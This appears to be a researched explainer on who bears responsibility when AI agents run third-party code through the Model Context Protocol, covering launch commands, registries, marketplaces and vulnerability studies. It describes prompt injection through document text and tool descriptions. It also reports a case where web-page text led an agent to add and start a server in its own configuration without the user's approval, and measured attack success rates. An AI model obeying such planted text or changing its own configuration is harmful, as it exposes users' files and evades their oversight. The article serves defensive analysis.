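# Who is responsible for the risk when AI agents run code

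## How an agent comes to run someone else's code

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model itself only produces text, so the agent has to run code to open a file, search a database or send a message. Much of that code comes from third parties rather than from the user or the company behind the agent. Several other parties stand between the code's author and the user's computer, including a standards project, the operators of catalogues and storage services, and the maker of the application. Each could lower the execution risk, which is the chance that code run by an agent harms the user, the user's organisation or others. Several have stated in writing that another party is responsible for isolating or checking the code.

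Many of these chains use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to external tools. The AI company Anthropic published it in 2024 and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the non-profit Linux Foundation, in December 2025. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers at the time and listed ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code among the products that had adopted the standard (*Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*).

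In MCP, the host is the application the user runs, such as a coding assistant or a desktop app. It contains the agent and starts the agent's tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to the agent, and despite its name it can run on the user's own machine. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host controls which servers connect, handles the user's consent and enforces security policy.

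### A tool that reads PDFs

Suppose a user asks a desktop assistant for a tool that can read a folder of PDF contracts. The files are on the user's computer, so the tool will probably run there too. Anthropic recommends installing a tool locally if it needs access to local files, and connecting by web address to services on the internet.

The host first looks in a marketplace, a catalogue from which users or agents install tools. The marketplace may have copied its entry from the MCP Registry, the official catalogue of MCP servers. An entry there gives the server's name, a description, where the code is stored and how to start it. According to the Model Context Protocol project, publishers must prove that they own the GitHub account or internet domain in the server's name. The user can learn from this check who published the PDF reader but not what it does, because the Registry holds no code.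 A marketplace can add its own ratings or security checks.

The entry points to a package in a package registry, a service that stores and distributes code, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. The registry's operators are the first people in the chain, other than the author, who have the code and can scan it for malware. But they don't know where the package will be installed. The same PDF reader may be installed on an empty test machine or on a laptop that holds a law firm's files.

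The next step is to download and start the server. This takes little setup in the Model Context Protocol project's guide for local servers, which uses Anthropic's Claude Desktop as its example. A configuration file names the package, and an option in the same file confirms the installation automatically. The host then starts the server every time the user opens the application. The runtime is the software that executes the code. In the guide's example it is Node.js, a separate program the user has already installed; in other products it is part of the host.

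The host's maker has more means of control at this point than anyone earlier in the chain, because the host has the command before it runs, can ask the user a question, and controls how the process starts. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires hosts that offer one-click installation to show the complete command and wait for approval. It also recommends that they start the server in a sandbox, which enforces limits on the files, network addresses and system functions a running program can reach. Approval is a weak check because a command typically consists of a package name and a few settings, and a user who reads all of it still knows nothing about the code inside the package.

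Without a sandbox, the new process has the user's permissions. The guide warns that the server "can perform any file operations you can perform manually". Its sample configuration lists two folders that the server may use, but the host just passes that list to the server as a setting, so the limit holds only if the server's code follows it. The host and local server communicate over MCP's stdio transport, in which the host starts the server as a local process and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that this transport is not a sandbox.

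The Model Context Protocol project's architecture overview describes how the model then calls the tool. The host requests the server's list of tools and receives each tool's name, description and expected input format. It combines the lists from all connected servers and makes the combined list available to the model. When the user asks for a summary of the March contract, the model picks the PDF tool based on its description and writes a call. The only information the model has about the tool is text that the server's author supplied. The host intercepts the call, routes it to the server and returns the result to the model.

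The host can pause at every call and ask the user for approval, as Claude Desktop does in the guide. This covers only calls that pass through the protocol. The server process runs from the moment the user opens the application, and the user is not asked about anything it does without a call from the model. MCP's design principles also say that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers. This limits what the host sends but does not stop a process with the user's permissions from opening the user's files directly.

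### Skills, plugins and the missing contract

The same PDF reader could also come as a skill, a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. Microsoft's *Agent Skills*, the documentation for skills in the company's agent framework, describes four loading stages. The agent starts with only the name and description of each skill, about 100 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). When a task matches a skill, the agent loads the full instructions, then any reference files it needs, and finally may run a script from the folder. A PDF skill might consist of a page of advice on reading tables and a short Python program that extracts the text.

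A plugin is an installable bundle for an agent that may contain skills, MCP servers and other code. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, it may also contain hooks, which are commands that run at fixed moments, such as after every edit. Installing a plugin can therefore add code that runs without the model deciding to call it. Anthropic tells users that "what the plugin runs, it runs as you". It says the marketplaces that list Claude Code plugins are catalogues, not hosted stores.

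All these routes need an execution contract, but often lack one. This is a stated agreement on how code will be run, with what permissions and isolation, and who enforces it. A very short contract for the PDF reader could allow the tool to read one folder, prohibit writing and network access, and require the host to enforce these limits through a sandbox.

Microsoft's skills documentation supplies sample software that runs a skill's scripts as ordinary local processes, and labels it as suitable for demonstration only. For production use, the documentation advises developers to consider sandboxing, limits on memory and running time, checks on inputs and a list of permitted scripts. The advice is sound, but it leaves each developer to decide which protections to provide, and a user who installs the finished application cannot tell from the skill whether the developer provided any.

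### Why full permissions matter more when a model chooses

Much desktop software has always run with its user's permissions. A PDF reader that a person installs can typically reach the same files as one that an agent starts. But when a person uses an honest program directly, their own choices limit what it does, because it opens the file they clicked. When an agent runs the program, the model chooses the tool, the file and the settings. The software company Red Hat warns that a model may judge an action appropriate even though the user never intended it, without malice on anyone's part. For example, somebody who asks an agent to tidy a folder of contracts may lose a signed copy that the model mistook for a duplicate, which could not happen if the agent's tools could only read files.

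The text of a PDF enters the model's input together with the user's request, so a sentence in the PDF that looks like an instruction can change what the model does next. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Because the host offers the model the tools of all its servers in one list, text that arrives through a harmless PDF reader can lead the model to call a different, more powerful tool. This can happen even when the PDF reader's code has no flaws for a scan to find.

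A sandbox reduces the damage in both situations without anyone having to predict the model's choices. But the user or the host must grant access folder by folder, and a tool that fails because it lacks a permission looks broken. This inconvenience probably explains part of the appeal of giving tools broad access by default, though it is a weak reason to give a PDF reader access to a whole user account.

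### Causing harm, preventing it and paying for it

Suppose the PDF reader's author releases a new version that copies the user's tax records to an outside address. The question of who is responsible can mean several things, and arguments about agents often switch between them. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates these meanings using a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

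Causal responsibility means having been a cause of the harm. Porter and colleagues count a party as a cause if its contribution was a necessary part of some set of conditions that were together sufficient for the result, even if it was not the main cause. By that test, the author, the registry that delivered the package, the host that started it and the user who asked for it are all causes of the theft.

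Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position, including the duty to prevent harm. Porter and colleagues propose that a duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable for whoever holds it, and compatible with their other duties. Requiring users to inspect every package before they approve it would not meet this standard, because they couldn't do it.

Legal liability means having to pay compensation or face punishment. To prove negligence, the most common ground for liability in English-speaking legal systems, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm falls within the scope of the duty. A defendant must therefore normally have caused the harm to be liable, but causing it is not enough. However, *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on modelling responsibility for safety-critical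 AI, notes that a party can be vicariously liable without having contributed to the harm, as employers sometimes are for their employees.

Hart's classification also includes moral responsibility, which concerns blame. Porter and colleagues warn that blame and liability tend to fall on the nearest human operator, who is often not the most culpable. They cite the 2018 case in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona and only the safety driver carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures. The user who clicked "approve" for the PDF reader is similarly exposed.

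When agents run other people's code, the most important sense of responsibility is the duty to prevent harm, because the parties can settle it in advance. Whoever wrote the malicious version is plainly culpable, but may be anonymous and out of reach. That leaves open which of the other parties should have contained the code. *What's my role?* labels the ways duties fail as duplicated, not communicated, or unassigned. The last label describes the PDF reader's case well.

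### Many hands, and Matthias's gap

Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described a version of this difficulty in government and called it the problem of many hands. Many officials contribute in many ways to a government's decisions, which makes it hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson argued for judging each official by what that person caused and willed. He rejected the usual answers, which place responsibility on the top of the hierarchy or on the group as a whole. Much of the judgment he proposed consists of deciding which excuses are valid.

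Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) recounts her 1996 warning that accountability was eroding in societies that relied on computers. She named four barriers to accountability: many hands, the treatment of bugs as a fact of life, the habit of blaming the computer, and the ownership of software without liability for it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) finds the same diffusion of responsibility around AI agents, concluding that responsibility in current agent systems is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable". The parties it considers potentially responsible include the owner, the user who triggered the action, the deploying organisation, and the developers of the framework that gave the agent its access.

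Andreas Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people can justly be held responsible only for what they can control. The operating manual of an ordinary machine specifies how it will behave, so control, and responsibility with it, passes from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who lights a candle is responsible if it burns down the house in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Control does not pass to the operator in this way when a machine learns while in use. Matthias imagines a lift that has adapted to a building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, at great cost. He calls this a responsibility gap because the manufacturer could not have foreseen the lift's behaviour and the operator did not choose it, so nobody had enough control to be held responsible.

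*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents, on the ground that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over what an agent does. That is a fair description of the model's choices, but it fits the PDF reader much less well. No one can predict which file the model will request, but the maker of the host can decide which files the process can open, and that decision holds whatever the model does. At nearly every step, some party is capable of exercising control. Matthias's manual points to a different problem, which is that each component comes with a document passing control and duty to the next party, and there may be no party at the end of the line that has agreed to take them on.

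*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) considers companies where agents write code faster than human reviewers can understand it. It defines a responsibility vacuum as a situation where a decision has taken effect and no one had both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it. The paper derives the problem from assumptions about limited human attention and offers no measurements, but its description fits the user at the installation prompt, who has every right to approve the PDF reader and no realistic way to judge it. The host's maker, by contrast, can contain the process but perhaps has no accepted duty to do so.

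The MCP documents assign security policy to the host, but a standards project cannot bind the company that builds a particular host. That company accepts the duty when it says so in its own terms or builds the protection into its product. An unowned boundary is a point where code or data passes between components and no party has accepted the duty to check or contain it. Some parties have good reason to refuse that duty. A catalogue that stores no code is badly placed to scan it, and a written protocol cannot confine a running process. But every refusal along the chain can be reasonable on its own terms, and the PDF reader can still start with access to everything the user has.

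## The MCP specification and the command that starts a local server

When the desktop assistant started the PDF reader, it ran a command from a configuration file. The MCP specification sets detailed rules for the messages that follow, but contains very little about the command itself. In April 2026 the security company OX Security called this launch mechanism a critical flaw in MCP. Anthropic and several companies that build on the protocol replied that the mechanism worked as intended.

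### How the launch works

A configuration entry for a local server names a program and the arguments that tell it what to do. The host's developer can pass both to a software development kit (SDK), a code library that the MCP project publishes for several programming languages. The SDK starts the program through the operating system and connects to its standard input and output. The host and the server can exchange protocol messages only after this connection is made.

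MCP documents use MUST for binding rules and SHOULD for recommendations. In Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the part of the 28 July 2026 specification that defines this transport, the binding rules govern messages. For example, each message must fit on one line, and the server must write only valid messages to its output. The document has no rule on who may choose the command, whether the user must approve it, or which files the new process may open. The client, the component of the host that manages the connection, "launches the MCP server as a subprocess". Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025), from the previous version, had the same launch rule and also recommended that clients support stdio whenever possible.

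The SDK can check whether a program is an MCP server only by starting it and waiting for a valid reply. If the command names a different program, the SDK reports an error, but the program has already run. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* presents this direct path from configuration to execution as the root of the flaw. To prevent harm, somebody must examine the command before launch or limit what the process can do afterwards.

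### What the MCP project leaves to others

In the June 2026 draft of the July specification, Model Context Protocol warns that tools "represent arbitrary code execution" and requires hosts to obtain the user's consent before calling one. It also acknowledges that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", and recommends that developers build consent and access controls into their products. A written protocol can't enforce them, but the MCP project also publishes the SDKs, which are software and could refuse a command or require confirmation.

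The project's security policy covers both the specification and the official SDKs. The maintainers accept reports of authentication bypasses, injection bugs, sandbox escapes and leaked access tokens. They exclude attacks between a client and a local server over stdio because, they say, "a malicious server already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". This is correct for the PDF reader, since more careful message handling in the SDK would not protect the tax records once a malicious version runs with the user's permissions.

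Under the Model Context Protocol's policy, "deployments that run stdio servers at reduced privilege" must enforce isolation themselves. This duty applies only to companies that have decided to restrict their servers, and the policy does not require any company to do so. It is also unclear who counts as a "deployment". It could be the host's maker, an employer's IT department, or a user who pasted an entry into a configuration file.

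The project's only binding rule about launch commands requires clients to show a consent dialog before a one-click installation. Delimarsky (2025) proposed the rule in July 2025, in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, after observing that the specification had no explicit requirements for such installations and that some clients could run a command without showing it to the user. The code editors Visual Studio Code and Cursor already asked for consent. The proposal, now final, also requires a warning that the command may be dangerous. It does not cover a web application that takes the command from a form, or an agent that edits the configuration file.

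The project's security guidance describes a malicious startup command in a client's configuration as a possible attack. It also recommends stdio for local servers because stdio restricts access to just the client, whereas other programs on the computer may be able to reach a server that listens on a network port. This restriction does not protect the user from the server itself. The subject remains open, since Model Context Protocol's security interest group lists process isolation for stdio among the topics it shares with the group responsible for transports.

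### OX Security's study

Four OX researchers began the study in November 2025 and published it on 15 April 2026. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, it started when they examined a feature of the open-source program GPT Researcher that let developers configure their own stdio server. They then looked for other products that let someone besides the developer influence the launch command, tested them, and reported their findings to more than 30 projects and companies.

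The SDK is safe enough when used as intended, with a developer writing a fixed command into the application. Problems arise when the application takes the command from somewhere else. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes several ways this happened. LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows, accepted any command from anyone who could reach a settings page. Flowise and Upsonic allowed only certain programs but did not check whether the arguments could make those programs run something else. DocsGPT and Letta AI offered only remote servers on their web pages, but the software behind the pages did not reject requests for local ones. In the code editor Windsurf, hostile text on a web page could lead the agent to add a server to its own configuration, and Windsurf started the server without asking the user.

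The advisory gives CVE numbers (identifiers in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities) for twelve products. The table combines the advisory with OX's summary of the study and the 1 May 2026 product-by-product check in VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*.

| Latest published status | Products |
|---|---|
| Fix released | LiteLLM (CVE-2026-30623), Bisheng (CVE-2026-33224), DocsGPT (CVE-2026-26015), Flowise (CVE-2026-40933) |
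| Warning added, behaviour unchanged | Upsonic (CVE-2026-30625) |
| No fix listed | GPT Researcher (CVE-2025-65720), Agent Zero (CVE-2026-30624), Fay (CVE-2026-30618), Jaaz (CVE-2026-30616), Langchain-Chatchat (CVE-2026-30617), LangBot (CVE-2026-54449), Windsurf (CVE-2026-30615) |

The advisory lists LangFlow and Letta AI without CVE numbers. Letta AI has fixed its hosted service, and VentureBeat rated LangFlow's fix as partial.

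The study's best evidence is that the researchers ran commands on six live platforms with paying customers, only some of which required an account. These tests show that commercial services lacked the check too, not just experimental code. OX also placed a harmless test server in nine of eleven marketplaces.

The study's headline numbers are weaker. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that also promotes its author's own security gateway, gives the smaller figure as 7,374 servers found through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. OX estimated the larger figure by extrapolating from the scan, and neither its summary nor VentureBeat's article shows the calculation.

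Even the measured figure of 7,374 servers is hard to interpret. flyingpenguin calls them confirmed as vulnerable, while VentureBeat describes them only as servers on public addresses with stdio active. Such a server may still require a login or accept only fixed commands, so the scan probably counts servers where the flaw could exist. The 150 million downloads appear to be a sum of 73 million for MCP's Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, another library for building MCP software. Downloads include repeated automatic installations, so the total does not measure the number of users or exposed machines.

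Abderrahmane Smimite, who audited an MCP server after reading OX's advisory, objected that its headline overstates the researchers' finding, which was command execution through untrusted launch settings. His objection is fair, and most local servers start from a command that the user or developer chose. But the narrower finding is well supported. The advisory lists five more vulnerabilities of the same kind that other researchers reported separately in 2025 and 2026, including one in Cursor and one in MCP Inspector.

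### What Anthropic answered

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, a month after Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation. Accounts of Anthropic's reply differ. flyingpenguin reproduces a statement in which Anthropic calls the behaviour "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and adds that "this design does represent a secure default". VentureBeat reported that "expected" was the only word Anthropic had put on record and that the rest was OX's characterisation. Anthropic had issued no public statement of its own by the time of that report and did not answer VentureBeat's questions.

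OX reports that Anthropic also said developers are responsible for cleaning the input, but only OX's paraphrase of that statement is public. LangChain, which makes a framework for building agents, is quoted directly on a very similar point. It told OX that "the application author" is responsible for validating untrusted input. Nine days after OX's first message, Anthropic changed the project's security file to recommend caution with stdio adapters, but it did not change the launch mechanism.

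Other software makers passed the duty on, in replies that flyingpenguin reproduces. FastMCP's maintainers answered that their library starts a process by design, "per the MCP specification". That specification leaves security to the developers who implement it. LangChain said the application's author was responsible, and Cursor replied that the user must accept any change to the configuration. Some application makers did take on the duty. LiteLLM, for example, repaired its product. But a developer who builds a new application on the same SDK still starts without the check.

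### Can the SDK make the launch safer?

OX proposed four changes. The SDKs could start only servers declared in a manifest, instead of accepting any command as text. They could keep a list of permitted programs and block risky ones by default. They could require developers to switch on a mode labelled as dangerous before passing in a command that might vary. Marketplaces could demand a security manifest signed by a developer whose identity they had verified. A change in the SDKs would protect a dependent product only after its maker adopted the new SDK and its users updated, so OX is too optimistic when it argues that a single change would protect every such product instantly.

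VentureBeat presents the case for the current design. Stdio is meant to start local programs, and MCP trusts whoever controls the configuration file. Someone who can edit that file on their own laptop can usually run any program there anyway. Restricting the command would either break the transport or move the problem into the program the command starts. The malicious PDF reader fits this argument because the same command started the harmless version, so no filter on commands could distinguish them.

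The bypass of Flowise's command filter also supports the present design, although OX draws the opposite conclusion. OX argues that the bypass shows how little application developers can achieve by checking commands, but a similar filter inside the SDK would have the same weakness unless it also controlled the arguments. A manifest that fixed the entire command would work better, but would make it harder for users to add servers that nobody had declared in advance.

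The defence is weakest in its assumption about who controls the configuration. A stranger could control it through LangFlow's settings page, and in Windsurf a model following instructions from a website could. In neither case had the owner of the computer chosen the command. The SDK cannot detect this because it receives only text, with no record of who wrote it. The application's developer knows where the text came from, which is the best reason to expect the developer to check it.

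Yet many development teams independently failed to do so. Carter Rees, an AI executive at the software company Reputation, told VentureBeat that a failure repeated across so many products is no longer a developer mistake but "a distributed failure mode". Each team could have used the SDK correctly, but the SDK did not warn them when they used it dangerously.

Of OX's proposals, the dangerous-mode switch is the hardest to reject on Anthropic's reported grounds. It would only make the developer acknowledge that outsiders might influence the command. The transport could still start any program, and the SDK would not have to judge whether a command is harmful. But some developers would surely copy the setting from an example without thinking, and the switch would not contain a malicious package.

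A sandbox is needed to contain the package. OX recommends sandboxing to users but does not include it among its four root fixes. Some vendors told OX that they already ran the code in a sandbox. OX agreed that this protected other users' data but said an attacker could still misuse the vendor's computing power.

### A test of the protocol's other weaknesses

Even if a local server started safely, its messages could still be unsafe. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) examined the December 2024 specification and tested whether MCP makes prompt injection more likely to succeed. They gave agents tools from existing security benchmarks, both through MCP servers and through direct function calls, and kept the attack texts and the tools' functions the same. The experiment used 847 attack scenarios, five servers and three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1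 70B.

Attacks succeeded in 26.4% of cases with direct calls and 52.8% with MCP. For instructions hidden in data that a server supplied, the rate rose from 31.2% to 47.8%, and for manipulated tool responses from 28.4% to 52.1%. The largest rise, from 19.7% to 61.3%, came when one server's output caused the agent to misuse another server. The paper's abstract gives the increase as 23–41%, but these figures are percentage points, and the range omits the 16.6-point increase for hidden instructions.

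Sampling, a feature that let a server ask the host's model to generate text, was another weakness. Attacks through sampling succeeded in 67.2% of cases, with no equivalent among direct calls. Maloyan and Namiot found that none of three hosts, Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue, showed users that such a request came from a server. They argued that the specification permitted this omission and that a binding rule would take the choice away from individual developers. This was their reply to the objection that the hosts were at fault, since any host could display a label. The same argument could support OX's dangerous-mode switch.

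The results also show that agents complete fewer tasks when servers are isolated from each other. When data could move freely between servers, agents completed 94.2% of tasks and cross-server attacks succeeded in 61.3% of cases. Asking the user before each transfer reduced these figures to 87.4% and 31.7%. Strict separation cut the attack success rate to 8.7%, but agents completed only 61.8% of tasks. A host's maker therefore has a commercial reason to avoid the strictest setting, even if it accepts responsibility for security.

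Maloyan and Namiot propose an extension, AttestMCP, in which servers present certificates for their capabilities, messages carry proof of their origin, and users authorise transfers between servers. It reduced the overall success rate of attacks from 52.8% to 12.4% and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per message. The result is hard to assess because they credit AttestMCP with the 8.7% rate they measured for strict separation, but describe its default as asking the user, for which they report 31.7%. The true number of unfinished tasks may therefore be higher than the default suggests.

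The models and the specification are also old now, and the certificates would not stop a local process from opening files outside the protocol. The paper's survey of 127 installation guides is more relevant to starting a local server. 73% of the guides had readers run a server directly from a code repository without verifying its integrity. People who follow such a guide control their own configuration, as MCP's trust model assumes, but they have little idea what they are authorising.

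### What changed on 28 July 2026

The July specification removed some of these weaknesses. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists sampling, Logging and Roots as deprecated. Roots is the feature hosts use to specify which folders servers should work in. All three will keep working for at least twelve months, but new products should not adopt them. Servers can also no longer send their own requests. If a tool needs confirmation, the server now returns a reply requesting it, and the client repeats its call with the answer attached.

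The project suggests passing folders through a tool's inputs or the server's configuration instead of using Roots. Such a setting has the same weakness as the folder list in the PDF reader's configuration.

The biggest change was the removal of sessions. Previously, a client and server began with a handshake, and a remote server could issue a session identifier that the client attached to later requests. An attacker who obtained the identifier could impersonate the client if the server made no further checks. Now every request carries the information needed to process it. The announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) gives reliability and scale as the main reasons for the change, because any copy of a server can now answer any request.

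The new version also tightened the rules for OAuth, a standard that lets a program use an online account without receiving its password. If the service that grants access includes its identity in its response, the client must check that identity before continuing. The client must not reuse credentials from one such service with another.

Without sessions, a server that has to remember something between calls, such as an open document, must assign it an identifier. The model receives this identifier and passes it back as an ordinary tool input. The server's developer must now make sure that whoever presents an identifier is entitled to use it, or one customer may be able to access another's data.

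Akamai, which sells security services, says the new version ends session hijacking at the protocol level and stops unsolicited prompts from servers. But it concludes that building critical security boundaries is now "entirely up to the developers". "Entirely" is an exaggeration, given the stricter OAuth rules. SecurityWeek also reports that server developers and platform operators increasingly make security decisions that the protocol once enforced.

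The Agentic AI Foundation is more favourable, arguing that companies can now govern MCP like the rest of their infrastructure. Remote requests include the method and tool names in their headers, so a company's gateway can block a call without reading the whole message. This helps employers who want to control remote servers centrally, but it does little for the PDF reader, because stdio messages have no headers and normally don't leave the computer. None of the changes on the project's list restricts the launch command or requires a sandbox.

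### Are binding security requirements missing?

In June, Syed (2026) complained in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* that the MCP specification "does not include normative security requirements", meaning binding ones. The document was an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It did not have the status of a standard and expired on 3 December 2026. The draft also describes a scanner for MCP servers that Syed develops and had tested only on purpose-built examples.

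The complaint is wrong as worded. The authorisation rules of Model Context Protocol (2026) require clients and servers to store access tokens securely, and forbid servers to accept tokens meant for someone else. Delimarsky's consent rule is also binding. One of Syed's own proposals, that servers refuse tool calls until the opening handshake is complete, soon became obsolete because the July version removed the handshake.

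The complaint is stronger for local processes, where the binding rules cover the consent dialog and the format of messages, and confinement is optional. Syed's draft would have changed this only in part. It would have required file tools to access only the folders they need, but the server's own code would have had to enforce that limit, and a malicious author would ignore it. Operators could confine the process from outside, but the draft would still only have recommended that they run servers with the least possible privilege.

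## The MCP Registry: a catalogue that relies on others to check the code

A host may take the launch command for a local server from a catalogue entry written by the server's publisher. Gooding (2025) reported in *MCP Community Begins Work on Official MCP Metaregistry* that before MCP had an official catalogue, host makers often scraped the description pages of code repositories or copied volunteer-maintained lists. The MCP project opened the MCP Registry in September 2025 to give host makers one shared source. The registry's maintainers verify who is entitled to use a server's name, but they leave scanning the code to the package registries that store it and the marketplaces that copy the entries.

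### What an entry contains

*The State of MCP Registries*, by the security company SafeDep, reproduces the complete entry for a server that SafeDep publishes. The entry has a name, a description, a version number, links to the source code and website, and the address of a container image, which packages a program with the other software it needs. The remaining fields specify Docker as the program that should run the image, stdio as the transport, and the arguments to pass. A host can assemble the whole launch command from them.

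The publisher supplies all of this, and Model Context Protocol (2025) called it "self-reported information" when it announced the registry. Publishers cannot edit a published entry and must submit a new version instead. An entry's code may be closed-source, as long as anyone can install the package or connect to the server.

### Who owns the name and the package

The registry checks that the publisher controls the GitHub account or domain in the server's name. It also checks that the publisher controls the package, by looking for the server's name inside it. Under Model Context Protocol's *Package Types*, an npm package must include the name in its settings file, a PyPI package in its description, and a container image in a label. Someone who can't change a package can't add the name, so they can't list another developer's package as their own.

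The rule is looser for MCPB, a format for ready-built programs that publishers release through GitHub or GitLab. The download address only has to contain the letters "mcp". The entry must also include a hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents, but the registry does not check that it matches the file. Hosts are supposed to do that before they install the file.

These checks connect a name to a package, but a dishonest publisher can pass them with a malicious package. SafeDep points out that they also allow typosquatting, in which someone picks a name that users will confuse with a well-known one.

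For a time, the registry's check on container images could fail without anyone noticing, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities. To read an image's label, the registry has to query the service that stores the image. If that service replied that it had received too many requests, the registry skipped the check and accepted the entry. Any logged-in publisher could therefore have attached their own server name to an image that somebody else controlled. For npm, PyPI and the other package types that OSV mentions, the registry treated a failed reply as an error.

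OSV rates the flaw's severity at 3.5 out of 10, which counts as low, and lists version 1.7.9 of the registry's software as the fix. The low score is reasonable because the flaw allowed a false claim about who had published an image but did not let anyone alter the image or read private data. Still, the label was the registry's only proof that the publisher of an entry controlled the image, and ownership is the main thing the maintainers commit to verifying.

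### Following the PDF reader through the chain

According to Model Context Protocol's description of the registry, it "delegates security scanning" to package registries and downstream marketplaces. Under Model Context Protocol's *Terms of Service* (2025), the registry's operators accept no responsibility for any listed server and "highly recommend" that users evaluate each one before deciding whether to use it.

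Suppose the PDF reader's author uploads it to npm and then lists it in the MCP Registry. npm can scan the package for malware, but it doesn't know whether an agent will run it. The scan may miss tool poisoning, in which an author hides instructions for the model in a tool's description, because those instructions are ordinary text. npm could recognise many MCP servers by the name that the MCP Registry requires in their settings files. The MCP documentation includes no request for npm to treat them differently, and the MCP Registry relies on the scanning that package registries already do.

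The MCP Registry then checks the entry's format and the two kinds of ownership, but not the code. For some servers, no package registry has examined the code either. The MCP Registry also lists remote servers, which run on the publisher's computers. Users reach them through a web address, so there may be no public package to scan. A remote server cannot open files on the user's laptop by itself, but it receives whatever the agent sends, which might include the text of a contract.

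The entry goes next to a marketplace. According to Model Context Protocol's guide, marketplaces should collect new entries about once an hour and keep their own copies. The format lets them add user ratings, download counts and scan results, but doesn't require it. If a marketplace only copies the entry, the host gets just the publisher's own description of the PDF reader.

The maintainers want hosts to use a marketplace, where somebody may have selected or checked the servers, instead of reading the official registry directly. But anyone can query the registry without logging in, and SafeDep explains how a host can fetch an entry with a single web request. A host that does this skips the only stage where the design provides for a check specific to MCP.

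Agents may also choose servers themselves. Gooding quotes Mahesh Murag of Anthropic, who described an agent that searches the registry, finds "an official server" it did not know about, installs it and completes the user's task. The registry can help the agent identify an official server by confirming that a server comes from the owner of a particular domain. But a listing in the official registry does not show that anyone has inspected the server, and an agent or a user could easily assume that it does.

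### What the maintainers remove

The MCP Registry's moderation policy says consumers "should assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that do not work, but not servers with bugs or security vulnerabilities. They could delete the PDF reader's entry if the reader secretly copied tax records, but the entry would stay if an unintentional flaw let a specially made PDF expose the same records.

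One argument for this distinction is that most widely used software has had vulnerabilities, and someone would have to judge which ones were serious enough to justify removal. But users will still find the vulnerable PDF reader in the catalogue, and any warning has to come from its author or from a marketplace.

Even removing malware takes several steps. According to Model Context Protocol's FAQ, anyone who finds a malicious server should report it to the package registry and then open a GitHub issue for the MCP Registry's maintainers. The maintainers can mark the entry as deleted, but it normally remains readable, and each marketplace decides whether to drop its own copy. A contributor to the GitHub discussion *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers* warned early on that marketplaces would have to check for deletions often, or they would keep offering a malicious server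 after the registry had removed it.

The registry now lets marketplaces request only the entries that have changed since a given time, which makes frequent checks easier. At the suggested rate of one check an hour, a marketplace could keep offering a deleted server for up to an hour, and one that ignores the deletion mark could offer it indefinitely. Deleting an entry also doesn't protect people who have already installed the server.

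### OX Security's test of the marketplaces

OX Security submitted a harmless server to eleven marketplaces, and nine accepted it. According to OX's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, those nine did not review the server, and only the registry that GitHub manages blocked it, which leaves one marketplace unexplained. OX's summaries of the test do not name the eleven, so it is unclear whether the official registry was among them.

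The test server that OX calls malicious does no harm, so a malware scanner would have little to find, and a marketplace could have scanned it and reasonably let it through. The test is therefore better evidence that strangers can get a server listed than that marketplaces would accept real malware. The test would be more informative if OX had reported why GitHub refused the server, since GitHub may have detected something in the code or may admit fewer publishers.

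Some months earlier, the academic paper *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), citing work by Song and colleagues, had similarly reported that the marketplaces Smithery, MCP.so and Glama had "yet to establish robust auditing pipelines".

Smithery was already doing some scanning by then. *Registry-level MCP security* (Dhanave, 2025) reported in April 2025 that the site had started to check every server with a tool called MCP-Scan and to show users the result before they connected. A server with hidden instructions in its tool descriptions would receive a visible warning. The criticism can still hold, because a scan of descriptions can miss harmful code in the package, and a warning leaves the decision to the user.

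Other catalogues do more to vet servers. Stacklok's *Registry criteria*, written for its ToolHive registry, provides for automated checks, manual review of matters such as documentation quality, and separate labels for verified and experimental servers. Stacklok also accepts only certain open-source licences, so outsiders can read the code of the servers it lists. PolicyLayer, which offers security policies for agents, says it grades 32,000 servers by what their tools can do, such as running code, reading credentials or moving money. It checks npm for new versions every ten minutes. These grades cover a risk that a malware scan does not, because a tool that can move money is dangerous if the model misuses it, even if the tool contains no malware.

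Delegating checks to downstream catalogues therefore works for some users. A user whose host draws on Stacklok's catalogue benefits from checks that another user's host may lack, even if both hosts offer the same PDF reader from the same original registry entry.

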